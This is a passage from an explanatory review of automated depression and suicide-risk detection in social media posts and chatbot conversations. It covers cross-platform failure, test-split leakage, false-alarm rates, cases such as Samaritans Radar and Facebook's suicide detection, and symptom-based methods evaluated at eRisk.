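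People have less reason to keep up appearances in private chats than in public posts, because they aren't writing for an audience of friends. But they mostly ask ChatGPT for help with tasks, and even in the group with high scores, more than 94% of conversations were about something other than mental health. The timing also matches poorly, because the PHQ-8 covers two weeks and the typical participant had been active for 13 months. However, the differences between groups were similar when the comparisons used only the last 90 days before the survey.

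De Freitas suggested that people who face discrimination may tell a chatbot things they wouldn't post on Facebook. This study can't settle whether that is true, because only 12 of the participants with high scores were Black and the researchers didn't collect anyone's public posts for comparison.

The study also doesn't show what a current language model could do. The researchers used a small one, GPT-4o mini, to label conversation topics, but their classifier only counted words. A stronger model that read a whole history might detect a sleepless month or a run of cancelled plans. Asking direct questions may matter more than the choice of model. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* contrasts unprompted Facebook posts with people's written answers to questions about their depression, which language models have scored with high validity. A program that asks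 such questions is closer to a questionnaire than to a social media classifier, and it requires people willing to answer.

### Moving a classifier to another platform

A classifier trained on one website may also fail on another, as Harrigian and colleagues found in 2020. The code they released, *emnlp 2020 mental health generalization* (Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze, 2020), lists two Twitter datasets and three from Reddit: RSDD, SMHD and the data from the 17-forum experiment. The researchers who built these datasets chose depressed users by different rules, removed different posts and matched controls differently or not at all, so moving between datasets changes more than the website. For example, a classifier that learned to spot long posts would do well on SMHD but fail on a dataset whose two groups write posts of equal length.

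In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, Pall and Yadav (2026) fine-tuned BERT and similar models on 35,556 posts labelled normal, depression, anxiety or stress. The AUC averaged over the four classes was about 0.98 on held-out posts from the same collection, but fell to between 0.64 and 0.69 on Reddit comments and to about 0.60 on tweets.

Much of that fall probably comes from the labels. The Reddit comments and tweets were labelled by emotion, and Pall and Yadav converted sadness, grief or disappointment into "depression" and anger into "stress". A model that correctly classified a disappointed football fan as healthy would be marked wrong. The texts were also far shorter, averaging 14 words on Reddit and 19 on Twitter, compared with 118 in the training collection. When the researchers trained the models further on a few hundred examples from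 the new platform, the AUC rose by 0.22 on average. This rise is consistent with the models having to learn a new definition of "depression" as well as a new style of writing.

Some changes of setting do less damage. *Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) found that language-based models could carry over between Facebook and text messages, even though people use the two differently.

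### Recognising the person instead of the mood

A careless test can make a classifier look accurate even when the labels come from questionnaires. Suppose Anna fills in a well-being questionnaire every day and always scores around 60, while Ben always scores around 30. If a researcher splits their days at random into training and test data, a model can learn that Ben says "mate" a lot and predict 30 whenever the word appears. Its predictions will be accurate even though it has learned nothing about mood.

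Tsakalidis, Liakata and colleagues (2018), in *Can We Assess Mental Health through Social Media and Smart Devices?*, tested how well models predict mood scores. They used 2,368 daily mood questionnaires from 27 people, along with those people's text messages and social media posts. They reported accuracy as *R*², the share of variation in the scores that a model explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average.

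| Test | Positive mood | Negative mood | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, with days split at random | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Only the person's identity, with days split at random | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Text, tested on a person not in the training data | −4.19 | −1.09 | −4.66 |

A model given only a code for who had filled in the form beat the model that used what people wrote. On new people, the text model did far worse than predicting each person's own average. That standard is harsh, because a program wouldn't know a new person's average. But the text model's errors also grew, with the typical error for well-being rising from 8.0 to 10.6 points on a scale from 14 to 70.

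Tsakalidis and colleagues found a second leak in studies that predict a person's mood from the previous two weeks of data. The 14 days before Tuesday and the 14 days before Wednesday have 13 days in common, so if Tuesday is in the training data and Wednesday is in the test data, the model is tested on nearly the same data it was trained on. When the researchers repeated one such test for positive mood with random numbers in place of the real data, sensitivity was 64%, the same as with the real data.

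Identifying a person from their vocabulary is unusually easy in a group of only 27, and the researchers expect the problem to be smaller in larger groups. The study also measured daily mood and well-being, not depression. The remedy is the same either way, which is to put everything one person wrote in either the training set or the test set, never both. The Facebook and Twitter studies did this, which is one reason to trust their lower scores more than the very high ones that Alhamed and colleagues reported.

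### Estimates for whole populations

A score that is nearly useless for one person can still be informative when averaged over thousands of people. The best evidence for this is *Robust language-based mental health assessments in time and space through social media* (Mangalik, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2023), which used 1.2 billion tweets posted in 2019 and 2020 by about 2 million Americans. A language model scored each user's depression and anxiety from 0 to 5. The researchers then weighted the users to resemble the population of their county and averaged the scores for each week.

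A Gallup survey asked people about sadness and worry over 22 weeks of 2020. Nationally, the weekly language-based anxiety scores correlated with worry at 0.68, and the depression scores correlated with sadness at 0.39. The second correlation is uncertain because, with 22 weeks of data, its 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.70. The evidence from 132 separate counties is stronger, because the weekly language scores and survey answers were significantly related there too.

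The survey may have weakened the match. Among counties with at least 50 Twitter users, Gallup's yearly county figures for sadness had a reliability of 0.33, compared with 0.97 for the language-based depression scores, where 1 means perfectly repeatable. Low reliability limits how closely a survey can match any other measure. Gallup also asked about sadness rather than depression, so the comparison can show that Twitter tracks a population's mood, but not that it tracks illness. After the murder of George Floyd, for instance, both the depression scores and the sadness reported to Gallup rose. People were evidently sadder, but neither measure shows how many had become clinically depressed.

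To see what averaging can and can't correct, split the error in each person's score into two parts:

score = true level + *b* + *e*

Here *e* is an error peculiar to that person, such as a habit of quoting bleak films, and *b* is a bias that affects everyone in the group. The individual errors are as likely to be positive as negative, so they largely cancel. If they have a standard deviation of σ, the error left in an average of *n* people is typically σ/√*n*. With σ = 0.5, that is 0.07 for 50 users and 0.035 for 200. Averaging doesn't reduce *b*. If a frightening week in the news adds 0.1 to everybody's score, the county's average will be 0.1 too high whether it has 50 users or 50,000. An error of that size would matter in the real data, because the weekly county scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.08 where there were more than 200 users.

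High reliability does not rule out bias. The researchers measured reliability partly by splitting users into two halves and checking that the halves agreed, but both halves would contain the same bias.

A constant bias cancels out when researchers compare a county with itself over time, which is how Mangalik and colleagues adjusted the 2020 scores, but a bias that changes is harder to remove. *The Problem of Semantic Shift* (2022) describes a classifier that estimated that depression on Reddit rose by more than 50% after the Covid-19 pandemic began, while other analyses of online text gave different results. During a lockdown, healthy people also write about being isolated and stuck at home, and a classifier trained in 2018 may count those words as signs of depression.

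Comparisons between places can also mislead, because the bias can differ between groups. If a model detects depression less well in Black users' posts, as Rai and colleagues found on Facebook, counties with many Black residents will appear to have less depression than they do. Weighting the sample to match the county's population corrects its demographic mix but not the model's scoring errors.

County averages can even produce a correlation in the wrong direction. An earlier study had found that counties with more negative language on Twitter had higher death rates from heart disease. Brown and Coyne (2018), in *Does Twitter language reliably predict heart disease?*, reran the analysis with suicide as the cause of death and found that counties with more negative language had fewer suicides.

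## How many alarms would be false in real screening, and what do errors cost?

Most alarms would be false. If 5% of people are depressed and a classifier correctly labels 80% of those with depression and 80% of those without it, 83% of the people it flags don't have depression. The harm a false alarm does depends on the response to it. A helpline message is a small nuisance to someone who doesn't need it, but a police visit can do serious harm.

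### The effect of prevalence

Take 1,000 people, 50 of them depressed, and a classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. It finds 40 of the depressed people and misses 10. It also flags 20% of the other 950, which is 190 people. Only 40 of its 230 alarms are right, which is a precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), of 17%. The general formula uses prevalence, the proportion of people who have the illness:

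PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The first product is the share of all people who are both depressed and flagged, here 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. The second is the share who are flagged but not depressed, here 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19. Dividing 0.04 by the sum of the two, 0.23, gives 0.17, the share of flagged people who are depressed.

| Depressed people per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
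|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |

The classifier is the same in every row. The bottom row matches studies that test on equal numbers of depressed people and controls, but the top two are closer to ordinary medical practice. *The diagnostic accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-2 (PHQ-2)* puts major depression at 5% to 10% of primary care patients. At 5%, a classifier that finds 80% of depressed people would need a specificity of about 96% for half its alarms to be right.

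The Facebook classifier that Eichstaedt and colleagues tested against medical records would do worse than the hypothetical one. With a cutoff that flags 15% of healthy people, it would find about 18 of the 50 depressed people and raise about 143 false alarms, so 11% of its alarms would be correct. At the same prevalence, only 23% of the PHQ-9 questionnaire's alarms would be correct.

Suicide risk is much rarer than depression, so at the same error rates a larger share of alarms would be false. OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A hypothetical detector that found 80% of these users and flagged 1% of everyone else would raise 1,200 true alarms and nearly 10,000 false ones per million users. OpenAI says its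 own system has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

### When a program judges every post

A program that checks posts one at a time gets many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless posts, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* posts is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts, a healthy person who writes 100 posts has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. After 500 posts, the chance is over 99%. To keep the chance to 5% over 100 posts, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless post in 2,000.

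Real errors aren't independent, because people repeat themselves. Someone who quotes a bleak film today will probably quote another next month, and a bereaved person may write mostly about their loss for weeks. Suppose a program wrongly flags 10% of posts from one in ten healthy users and none from the rest. It still flags 1% of healthy users' posts overall, but if each user writes 100 posts, only about 10% of them get any false alarms, and those users get about ten each.

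Requiring several flagged posts before raising an alarm helps less when errors are concentrated in a few users. If errors were independent, requiring three flags in 100 posts would reduce the share of healthy users with an alarm from 63% to 8%. In the example with one error-prone user in ten, the share would stay at about 10%, because nearly all of those users would still reach three flags.

In one American school district, the Gaggle monitoring program flagged about 10% of students in a year, according to the investigation that Value the Markets republished. At the district's arts school, it flagged about one in four. These counts include justified alerts and alerts about dangers other than depression, but students who write more fiction and poetry may well set off more alarms.

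### How often family doctors are right

Family doctors also miss many depressed patients and diagnose depression in others who don't have it. Mitchell, Vaze and Rao (2009) pooled 41 studies of 50,371 patients in *Clinical diagnosis of depression in primary care*. The studies compared doctors' unaided diagnoses with structured or semi-structured interviews. The doctors recognised depression in 47% of the patients who had it, and recorded it in the notes of 34%.

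In the 19 studies that also measured false alarms, the doctors' sensitivity was 50% and their specificity 81%. About 22% of patients had depression, and 42% of the doctors' positive diagnoses were right. For every 100 patients, doctors found about 10 depressed people, missed another 10 and wrongly identified 15 others as depressed. At a prevalence of 5%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, only 12% of positive diagnoses would be right, about the same as the Facebook classifier's 11%.

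Doctors can revise their first impression, however, and one who is unsure can ask another question or arrange a second appointment. Mitchell and colleagues found better accuracy in studies that followed patients for 3 to 12 months.

Doctors' records can have few false alarms and still miss most cases. *Assessing and predicting adolescent and early adulthood common mental disorders* compared British primary care records with a standard interview of 3,084 people aged 17 or 18, of whom 7.9% were depressed. Depending on how the researchers defined a recorded case, the records identified between 4% and 24% of the depressed participants. Specificity was above 97.8%, and the interview also found depression in roughly half of the participants recorded as depressed. In poorer countries, the alternative to a classifier may be almost no detection. *Under detection of depression in primary care settings*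 reviewed 12 reports from low- and middle-income countries. Clinicians detected none of the depressed patients in four reports and under 12% in another five.

Wolohan and colleagues' retrained Reddit classifier found about 60% of depressed users and flagged 10% of controls. Those figures look better than the doctors', but the classifier only had to separate r/depression posters from r/AskReddit posters, while doctors have to distinguish depression from the tiredness, pain and worry that bring other patients to the surgery.

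AUCs from different populations aren't comparable, because AUC depends on the kinds of people in each group, though not on prevalence alone. Suppose a classifier's scores follow a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 for healthy people, 0.5 for mildly depressed people and 2 for severely depressed people. Its AUC would be 0.92 in a study of severe cases and 0.64 in a study of mild ones. An AUC of 0.69 on hospital patients' Facebook posts and one of 0.56 on online workers' tweets therefore don't show which classifier is better. To find out, researchers would have to test both classifiers on the same people, against the same assessment.

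### Samaritans Radar

The British charity Samaritans launched a Twitter monitoring tool called Radar on 29 October 2014 and suspended it nine days later. Radar used a list of keywords and phrases to find tweets by people who might be struggling to cope. It then emailed each tweet, with advice on how to help, to any subscriber who followed the person who wrote it. Samaritans acknowledges that nobody notified the people being monitored or asked for their consent.

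Radar did not clearly separate depression from suicide risk. Cardiff University's *Collaborative Online Social Media Observatory contributes to potentially life-saving mobile app* (2014) describes Radar as a tool for noticing friends who may be depressed or contemplating suicide. But the research behind it had produced a vocabulary of suicidal thoughts, and many depressed people have no suicidal thoughts.

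According to Digiday, Radar had 3,000 subscribers and monitored more than 1.6 million accounts, or over 500 per subscriber. If each account posted twice a day and Radar wrongly flagged one tweet in 1,000, a subscriber would have received about one false alarm a day. The real rate may have been worse. Digiday, citing The Register, reported that only 4% of flagged tweets had been validated as genuine, which would mean 24 unconfirmed alarms for every confirmed one. That figure is second-hand, with no explanation of who checked the tweets or how, so it is only a rough guide. For comparison, 28% of the language model's flags in the Bluesky study were correct.

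One reporter set off an alert with a joke about people offering to lend him a gas oven. The Register's *Yes, Samaritans, the law does apply to you* (2014) warned that people would start to ignore the alert emails if too many were false. They could then ignore a correct alert as well.

The objections that led to the suspension were mostly about privacy and safety. Critics pointed out that a bully or stalker could subscribe as easily as a friend and learn when the target was most vulnerable, a risk that better detection would have increased.

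### Facebook's suicide detection

Facebook's system, which began in 2017, looks for suicide risk, not depression. The first version relied on keywords and phrases, which also matched common exaggerations, such as users saying they had so much homework they wanted to kill themselves. In *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*, Card (2018) reports that early machine-learning models also produced too many false positives to be useful to the human reviewers.

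The engineers improved the model by replacing the ordinary posts in its negative examples with posts that worried users had reported and trained reviewers had judged harmless. Many resembled the homework example, so the model had to learn to tell exaggeration from a real threat.

Facebook's software also used the comments under each post. "Tell me where you are" tended to appear under urgent cases and "Call anytime" under less urgent ones. The software combined scores for the post and comments with details such as the time and day, and sent high-scoring posts to reviewers. According to Facebook (2018), false positives slowed the reviewers' response to people who needed help, but the company ran a mix of classifiers to maximise recall. The reviewers could show the user support options or, if the danger seemed imminent, contact the emergency services.

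According to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018), Facebook's automated detection had led to 3,500 reports to emergency responders in a year by November 2018, or about ten a day. That count doesn't show how often the system was right. Facebook said that, for privacy reasons, it didn't track the outcomes of its calls to the police, so even the company may not have known how many were necessary.

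The New York Times obtained four police reports for *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role* (2018). In one, Facebook's call helped officers in South Carolina find a man during a suicide attempt. In two others, from Massachusetts and Georgia, officers had already reached the person when Facebook called. The fourth concerned a woman in Ohio who had posted that she intended to kill herself. She told the officer that she had no suicidal thoughts, but he said she must go to hospital, voluntarily or in custody, and drove her there. The report doesn't establish whether this was a false alarm, since people may deny a real intention to kill themselves or post about one they don't have. The other three cases involved live video, so they give little evidence about text classifiers.

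Meta's *Suicide prevention* page still describes automated detection in Facebook and Instagram posts and live video, with alerts to emergency services when the risk seems imminent.

### What companies published in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed recent error figures also concern suicide and self-harm. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. A separate classifier monitors what users type and displays crisis resources if it detects a risk. The researchers had a language model assess every conversation four times, then asked psychologists to read the 344 that the model had flagged and the classifier had not.

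| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs in which the judge had to see a risk | At least 1 of 4 | At least 3 of 4 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also flagged by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 |

The classifier had therefore missed 80 conversations that contained suicide or self-harm risk. The chatbot had provided crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three involved self-harm but not suicide, and in one the only clue was the abbreviation "SH". Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38% for the chatbot and classifier together, which is three of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. The classifier alone missed 80 of 536, or 15%, if every conversation that both it and the judge flagged was genuine. The rate would be higher if some of those were not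 genuine, or if both overlooked other conversations that contained risk.

The study gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier because the psychologists didn't read the conversations it flagged. Among the judge-flagged conversations they did read, 84% of those flagged under the looser rule contained no suicide or self-harm risk, compared with 49% under the stricter rule. The stricter rule may also have left some real cases undetected, because nobody read the conversations that the judge flagged only once or twice.

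Larger companies have published less about detection errors. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk, but a chatbot's replies and the classifier that triggers an alert can fail separately. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 4.5 model responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk, but gives no error rate for the classifier that displays a helpline banner. Anthropic designed that classifier to flag fictional scenes about suicide too, so showing the banner to a novelist isn't necessarily an error by the company's standard.

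OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that can alert a friend or relative the user has chosen. Software first flags a possible risk of serious self-harm, and trained reviewers check the case before any message goes out. OpenAI concedes that a notification may not always reflect what the person is experiencing, but doesn't say how often this happens. Meta likewise accepts, in *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026), that some of its alerts to parents about teenagers' Instagram searches will have no real cause.

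Schools that buy monitoring software have the same difficulty. Fortune reports that technology companies don't disclose their false-alert rates, so outsiders can learn them only when schools count the false alerts themselves.

### What each error costs

Someone the classifier misses may go without treatment for longer, and untreated depression tends to worsen other health problems. In the example of 1,000 people, the label "not depressed" is wrong for only 1.3% of those who receive it, but those ten people could take it as a reason to put off seeing a doctor. The harm is greatest if the program replaces a questionnaire or an appointment that would have found the illness.

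A false alarm can lead to a wrong diagnosis. In the trial described in *Improving the precision of depression diagnosis in general practice*, some doctors assessed patients as usual and others used a questionnaire to look for cases. Doctors diagnosed depression that a standard interview did not confirm in 7% of patients assessed as usual and 17% of those in the questionnaire group. Those patients may take medication they don't need, or have a stigmatising label in their records.

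Unwanted contact can do more damage, especially if it involves the police. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention*, Marks (2019) lists unnecessary confinement, violent confrontations with officers and an increased risk of suicide among the possible harms. A lawyer quoted by Fortune says many children remember an involuntary psychiatric examination as traumatic. These harms come from emergency responses to suspected suicide risk, so a program that only suggested a depression questionnaire would be much less likely to cause them.

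People may also post less openly if they know that software is monitoring their posts. Some Twitter users with mental health problems felt that Radar would force them to censor themselves, according to Responsible Data, but nobody measured whether they did. If users did censor themselves, false alarms would eventually cause misses, because the people with most reason to fear an alarm would stop writing the posts needed to detect depression.

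### Where to put the cutoff

A lower cutoff finds more depressed people and raises more false alarms. The right balance depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Flagging someone is worthwhile if

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

where *p* is the probability that the person is depressed, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. If a miss is 19 times as costly, the program should flag anyone whose probability is above 1/(1 + 19), or 5%.

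The next table applies this to the invented classifier and the same 1,000 people, assuming that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The last column gives the cost ratio *M*/*F* at which each cutoff is best.

| Non-depressed people flagged | Depressed people found (of 50) | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Best if a miss is this many times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
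| 40% | 46 | 380 | 11% | 51 |
| 20% | 40 | 190 | 17% | 19 |
| 5% | 26 | 48 | 35% | 5 |
| 1% | 13 | 10 | 58% | 1.6 |

A low cutoff, near the top of the table, is reasonable for sending a message with a helpline number, because a healthy person can ignore it. Telling a parent or employer requires a much higher cutoff. Even the cutoff in the bottom row is too low for sending the police, since four in ten alarms would be false and depression alone isn't an emergency. A system that can take several kinds of action therefore needs a separate cutoff for each.

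Doctors face the same choice. *Interventions to improve the detection of depression in primary healthcare* describes a programme that included training in detection. In one practice, sensitivity rose from 25% to 50% while specificity fell from 94% to 72%. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of them depressed, doctors would find 25 more depressed people but raise 198 more false alarms, about eight for each extra person found. In another practice, sensitivity rose from 60% to 83% and specificity fell only from 62% to 60%, so better detection doesn't always add that many false alarms.

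The cost rule works only if *p* is right for the people being screened. If 5% of them are depressed, a classifier trained on equal numbers of depressed people and controls might report a probability of 80% for someone whose real chance is 17%. To correct this, the developer can convert the 80% to odds of 4 to 1 and multiply by the real odds of depression, 1 to 19. This gives odds of 4 to 19, or a probability of 17%. Without the correction, a program set to flag people at 50% or above would flag people whose real chance is as low as 5%.

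## What reduces these errors?

The best-supported remedy is to base a classifier's predictions on symptoms instead of vocabulary. In tests on three Reddit datasets, this raised F1 on unfamiliar data by about 0.07 on average. Training on posts written before a diagnosis also helps. Comparing people's posts with their own earlier ones and including the surrounding conversation in the input look promising, but the evidence is weaker.

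### Training on posts from before diagnosis

After a diagnosis, people often write about therapy and medication, and a classifier can learn to use these topics as shortcuts. Liu, Biester and Mihalcea therefore trained classifiers only on what users had written before their diagnosis (*Improving Mental Health Classifier Generalization with Pre-diagnosis Data*, 2023).

Researchers tested the classifiers on people whose labels came from a survey rather than from their posts. Training on the earlier posts improved many types of classifier, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on one model's design.

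The method needs a diagnosis date, which is often hard to recover from posts. It also still relies on posts by people who later disclosed their illness publicly and who may have been unusually frank beforehand. Some of their early posts may predate the illness. If someone fell ill in 2019 and was diagnosed in 2020, their cheerful posts from 2014 would still be labelled "depressed". Harrigian and Dredze think only a small fraction of a person's posts is likely to suit training. Using only the last few months before diagnosis would reduce this problem but leave much less text.

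Nor does the restriction make detection easy. Eichstaedt and colleagues' Facebook classifier, with its AUC of 0.69, also used only posts from before diagnosis.

### Basing the decision on symptoms

A fine-tuned BERT model can use anything in a post that helps it predict the label. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (Nguyen, Yates and colleagues, 2022) restricts the model to the nine symptoms in the PHQ-9. Nine detectors each score every post for one symptom. A second model receives only the detectors' output for a user's first 400 posts and predicts whether the user is depressed. A post such as "One in twenty adults has depression" should score low on all nine symptoms, so the word "depression" should have little effect on the prediction.

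To train the detectors, the researchers searched posts for phrases such as "can't sleep" and discarded matches that were negated, hypothetical, cheerful or about another person. They also made counterexamples by changing "I" to words such as "she", to teach the detectors to ignore someone else's symptoms. Putting the discarded matches back into the training data lowered the detectors' average F1 by nearly 0.12.

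The main experiment trained each model on one Reddit dataset and tested it on another. The datasets were RSDD, eRisk 2018 and a rebuilt version of Wolohan and colleagues' data, which compares r/depression users with r/AskReddit users. In the table, "scores" means the second model received one number per symptom, and "vectors" means it received the detectors' more detailed internal numbers.

| Trained on | Tested on | F1, BERT | F1, symptom scores | F1, symptom vectors |
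|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/depression data | eRisk 2018 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| r/depression data | RSDD | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| RSDD | eRisk 2018 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| RSDD | r/depression data | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| eRisk 2018 | RSDD | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| eRisk 2018 | r/depression data | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The symptom models improved most when the training labels came from forum membership, probably because those labels are the easiest to predict from cues other than symptoms. In the other four tests, the vectors raised F1 by only 0.04 on average.

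The largest gain, in the top row, is partly misleading. BERT ranked the users in that test about as well as the symptom models did (AUC 0.84, compared with 0.85 and 0.86), but its cutoff didn't suit the new data. The gain in the second row is more convincing because AUC also rose, from 0.66 to 0.78 with symptom scores.

When the training and test data came from the same dataset, BERT did better than the symptom models. On eRisk 2018, for example, its F1 was 0.71, compared with 0.54 for symptom scores. Some of that lead probably came from shortcuts specific to the dataset. Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding to the nine symptom scores a tenth number per post that the model could use for anything. F1 within eRisk 2018 rose from 0.54 to 0.73. But when they trained this version on the r/depression data and tested it on RSDD, its AUC was 0.59, compared with 0.78 without the extra number.

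The symptom detectors also make mistakes. On 900 hand-labelled examples, their F1 ranged from 0.54 for loss of interest to 0.87 for changes in eating. False alarms included "I completely lost my interest in him" and "I can't concentrate on that movie". The researchers also found it hard to tell an ordinary bad mood from a depressive one, so this method guards better against false alarms about campaigners than against false alarms about people having a bad week.

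Symptom models would not help identify a depressed photographer who writes only about lenses. All nine symptom scores would stay near zero, and the second model would have no other information to use. The experiment also couldn't measure how many depressed people the symptom models would miss because they don't write about their symptoms, since all three datasets used proxy labels.

### Finding the sentence that shows a symptom

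A program can pick out the sentences that mention symptoms and leave the judgement to a clinician, instead of labelling the person itself. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to find such sentences among 17.5 million written by 9,000 Reddit users. Teams ranked sentences by their relevance to each of the 21 BDI-II symptoms. A sentence counted as relevant only if it was about the symptom and gave information about the writer's own state, so one about a brother's insomnia didn't count.

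On average, 88% of the best system's top ten sentences for each symptom were relevant according to at least two of three annotators, but only 51% were relevant according to all three. The annotators found the task hard. Across all symptoms, all three accepted just 56% of the sentences that at least two had accepted.

Removing sentences that aren't in the first person may be a simple way to exclude posts about other people. When one team did this, the share of relevant sentences in its top ten rose from 65% to 77%. But a sentence can be relevant to a symptom without showing that the writer has it. "I feel quite happy lately" counted as relevant to sadness because it describes the writer's mood, so another step must decide whether the symptom is present.

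Language models can do that step if they are given criteria for what counts as evidence. In *Learning Evidence of Depression Symptoms via Prompt Induction*, Bao, Perez and colleagues (2026) used a large model to write a short guideline for each symptom from labelled examples. The examples were up to 15 sentences that showed the symptom and an equal number that didn't, some of which showed a different symptom. Each guideline covered what counted as evidence, what didn't and how to treat borderline cases. Eight smaller models then used the guidelines to classify new sentences.

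Giving the models guidelines for each symptom produced the best F1 for six of the eight. The top performer, a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, improved from 0.27 with only the symptom's name and definition to 0.39 with guidelines, which is still low. F1 was 0.71 for crying and zero for loss of energy, whose guideline used words such as "tired" and "drained" that also describe fatigue. On a second dataset, guidelines barely raised the score for depression, from 0.594 with definitions alone to 0.598.

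Bao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the benefit may come from the larger model that wrote the guidelines. A clinician can read and correct a guideline without any retraining, which is an advantage over fine-tuning.

### Comparing people with their own past

Some people always write gloomily, and a program could avoid flagging them by looking for changes in each person's posts. Suppose it gives each week of posts a depression score from 0 to 2. A fan of bleak films always scores about 0.9, while another user normally scores 0.2 but has scored 0.6 for the past month. A cutoff of 0.8 for everyone flags the film fan and misses the other user. A rule that looks for a rise of 0.3 above a person's usual score flags the second user and not the film fan.

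A rule that flags people whose writing has changed would still flag many who are bereaved. It would also miss someone who has been depressed for as long as they have been posting.

*Explainable Detection of Depression Status Shifts from User Digital Traces* (Belcastro, Gervino and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for such changes. A BERT-based classifier estimates the probability that each post shows no, moderate or severe depression. The system multiplies these probabilities by 0, 1 and 2 and adds the results to score the post, so probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would give 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. It averages the scores for each day, smooths the averages and draws a straight line from the first day to the last. It splits the line at the day whose smoothed score is furthest from it, then repeats the process on the new segments until there are ten. A language model describes each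 segment and combines the descriptions into a report.

These reports covered 84% of the main topics in users' posts, compared with 41% for a summary written in one pass. Four language models also rated them higher, with averages of 3.9 to 4.8 out of 5 on the eRisk 2018 data, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 for the one-pass summaries. These results show that the reports were fuller and easier to follow, but the researchers had no clinical assessments to check whether anyone's depression changed on the dates the system picked.

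The method may also find changes where there are none. It keeps splitting until it has ten segments or the lines fit perfectly, so a healthy user whose scores vary slightly would also get ten phases.

Errors by the underlying classifier can create false changes too. In one user's history, it labelled a post about a diagnosis and a past hospital stay "severe", and a post in which the user anticipated their own suicide "moderate". The scores for those two days were 0.59 and 0.26. If a classifier gives high scores to disclosures of past illness, the day someone first mentions an old diagnosis will look like a relapse.

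### Adding the rest of the conversation

The meaning of a reply like "Same here" depends on whether it answers a plea for help or a photo of a new bike. Since 2025, eRisk has therefore given teams the full Reddit threads in which each user posted, including other people's comments. Threads arrive one at a time, and after each one a system must either raise an alert, which it cannot withdraw, or wait for more.

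The 2025 results come from Parapar and colleagues, and the 2026 results come from Chiu (2026), *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2*. The 2026 recall is calculated from precision and F1.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the test | 909 | 523 |
| Best F1 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Precision | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Threads before a typical correct alert | 8 | 9 |

The 2025 winner, from the Harbin Institute of Technology, missed about 6 of 102 depressed users and flagged about 29 of 807 controls. That is far better than most earlier results on Reddit users, but it doesn't prove that the conversations caused the improvement. The team with the second-best F1, 0.79, used a support vector machine with TF-IDF word counts, a method that predates BERT.

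Chiu made a more direct comparison between two versions of one system. Adding other people's comments raised precision on the official test from 0.71 to 0.80, while recall barely changed, from 0.66 to 0.65. Chiu suggests that the comments helped separate people who write sympathetically about depression from people who have it. But the two versions had identical precision on the validation data, so the improvement needs repeating.

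Conversations can also contain new shortcuts. In the 2025 data, depressed users' threads averaged 65 comments, compared with 45 for control users' threads. The depressed users had also written about 2.6 times as much text by any given point, and Chiu's classifier used the word count as an input. It could have flagged some people partly because they wrote a lot.

Waiting for more evidence helped little. Chiu's system raised an alert only after three confident predictions in a row, to avoid reacting to one emotional post, but this reduced false alarms on the validation data only from 17 to 16. Nine control users kept getting very high scores because they wrote with empathy about other people's depression or described their own past episodes. For three depressed users, the estimated probability of depression never rose above 0.30 in hundreds of rounds. More posts of the same kind would not correct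 either error.

Selecting posts that resemble symptoms made Chiu's system worse. Its error score, which penalises misses, false alarms and late alerts, rose from 0.027 to 0.055. The filter kept the sympathetic users' most depressive-sounding posts, much as *PAT* kept bleak quotations, and discarded less overt posts by people who were depressed. The Harbin team also selected posts by their similarity to symptoms, but it trained the selection and the classifier together, which may explain why selection worked better there.

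Adding plausible signs of depression to a classifier does not necessarily prevent errors either. Kara, Martín Peña and Raithel (2025), in *FU-TU-DFKI@eRisk 2025*, combined MentalBERT with negative sentiment, posting at night and typical uses of "I". Their system found 97% of the depressed users, but its precision of 0.17 implies that it also flagged about 60% of the controls.

### Interviewing a simulated person

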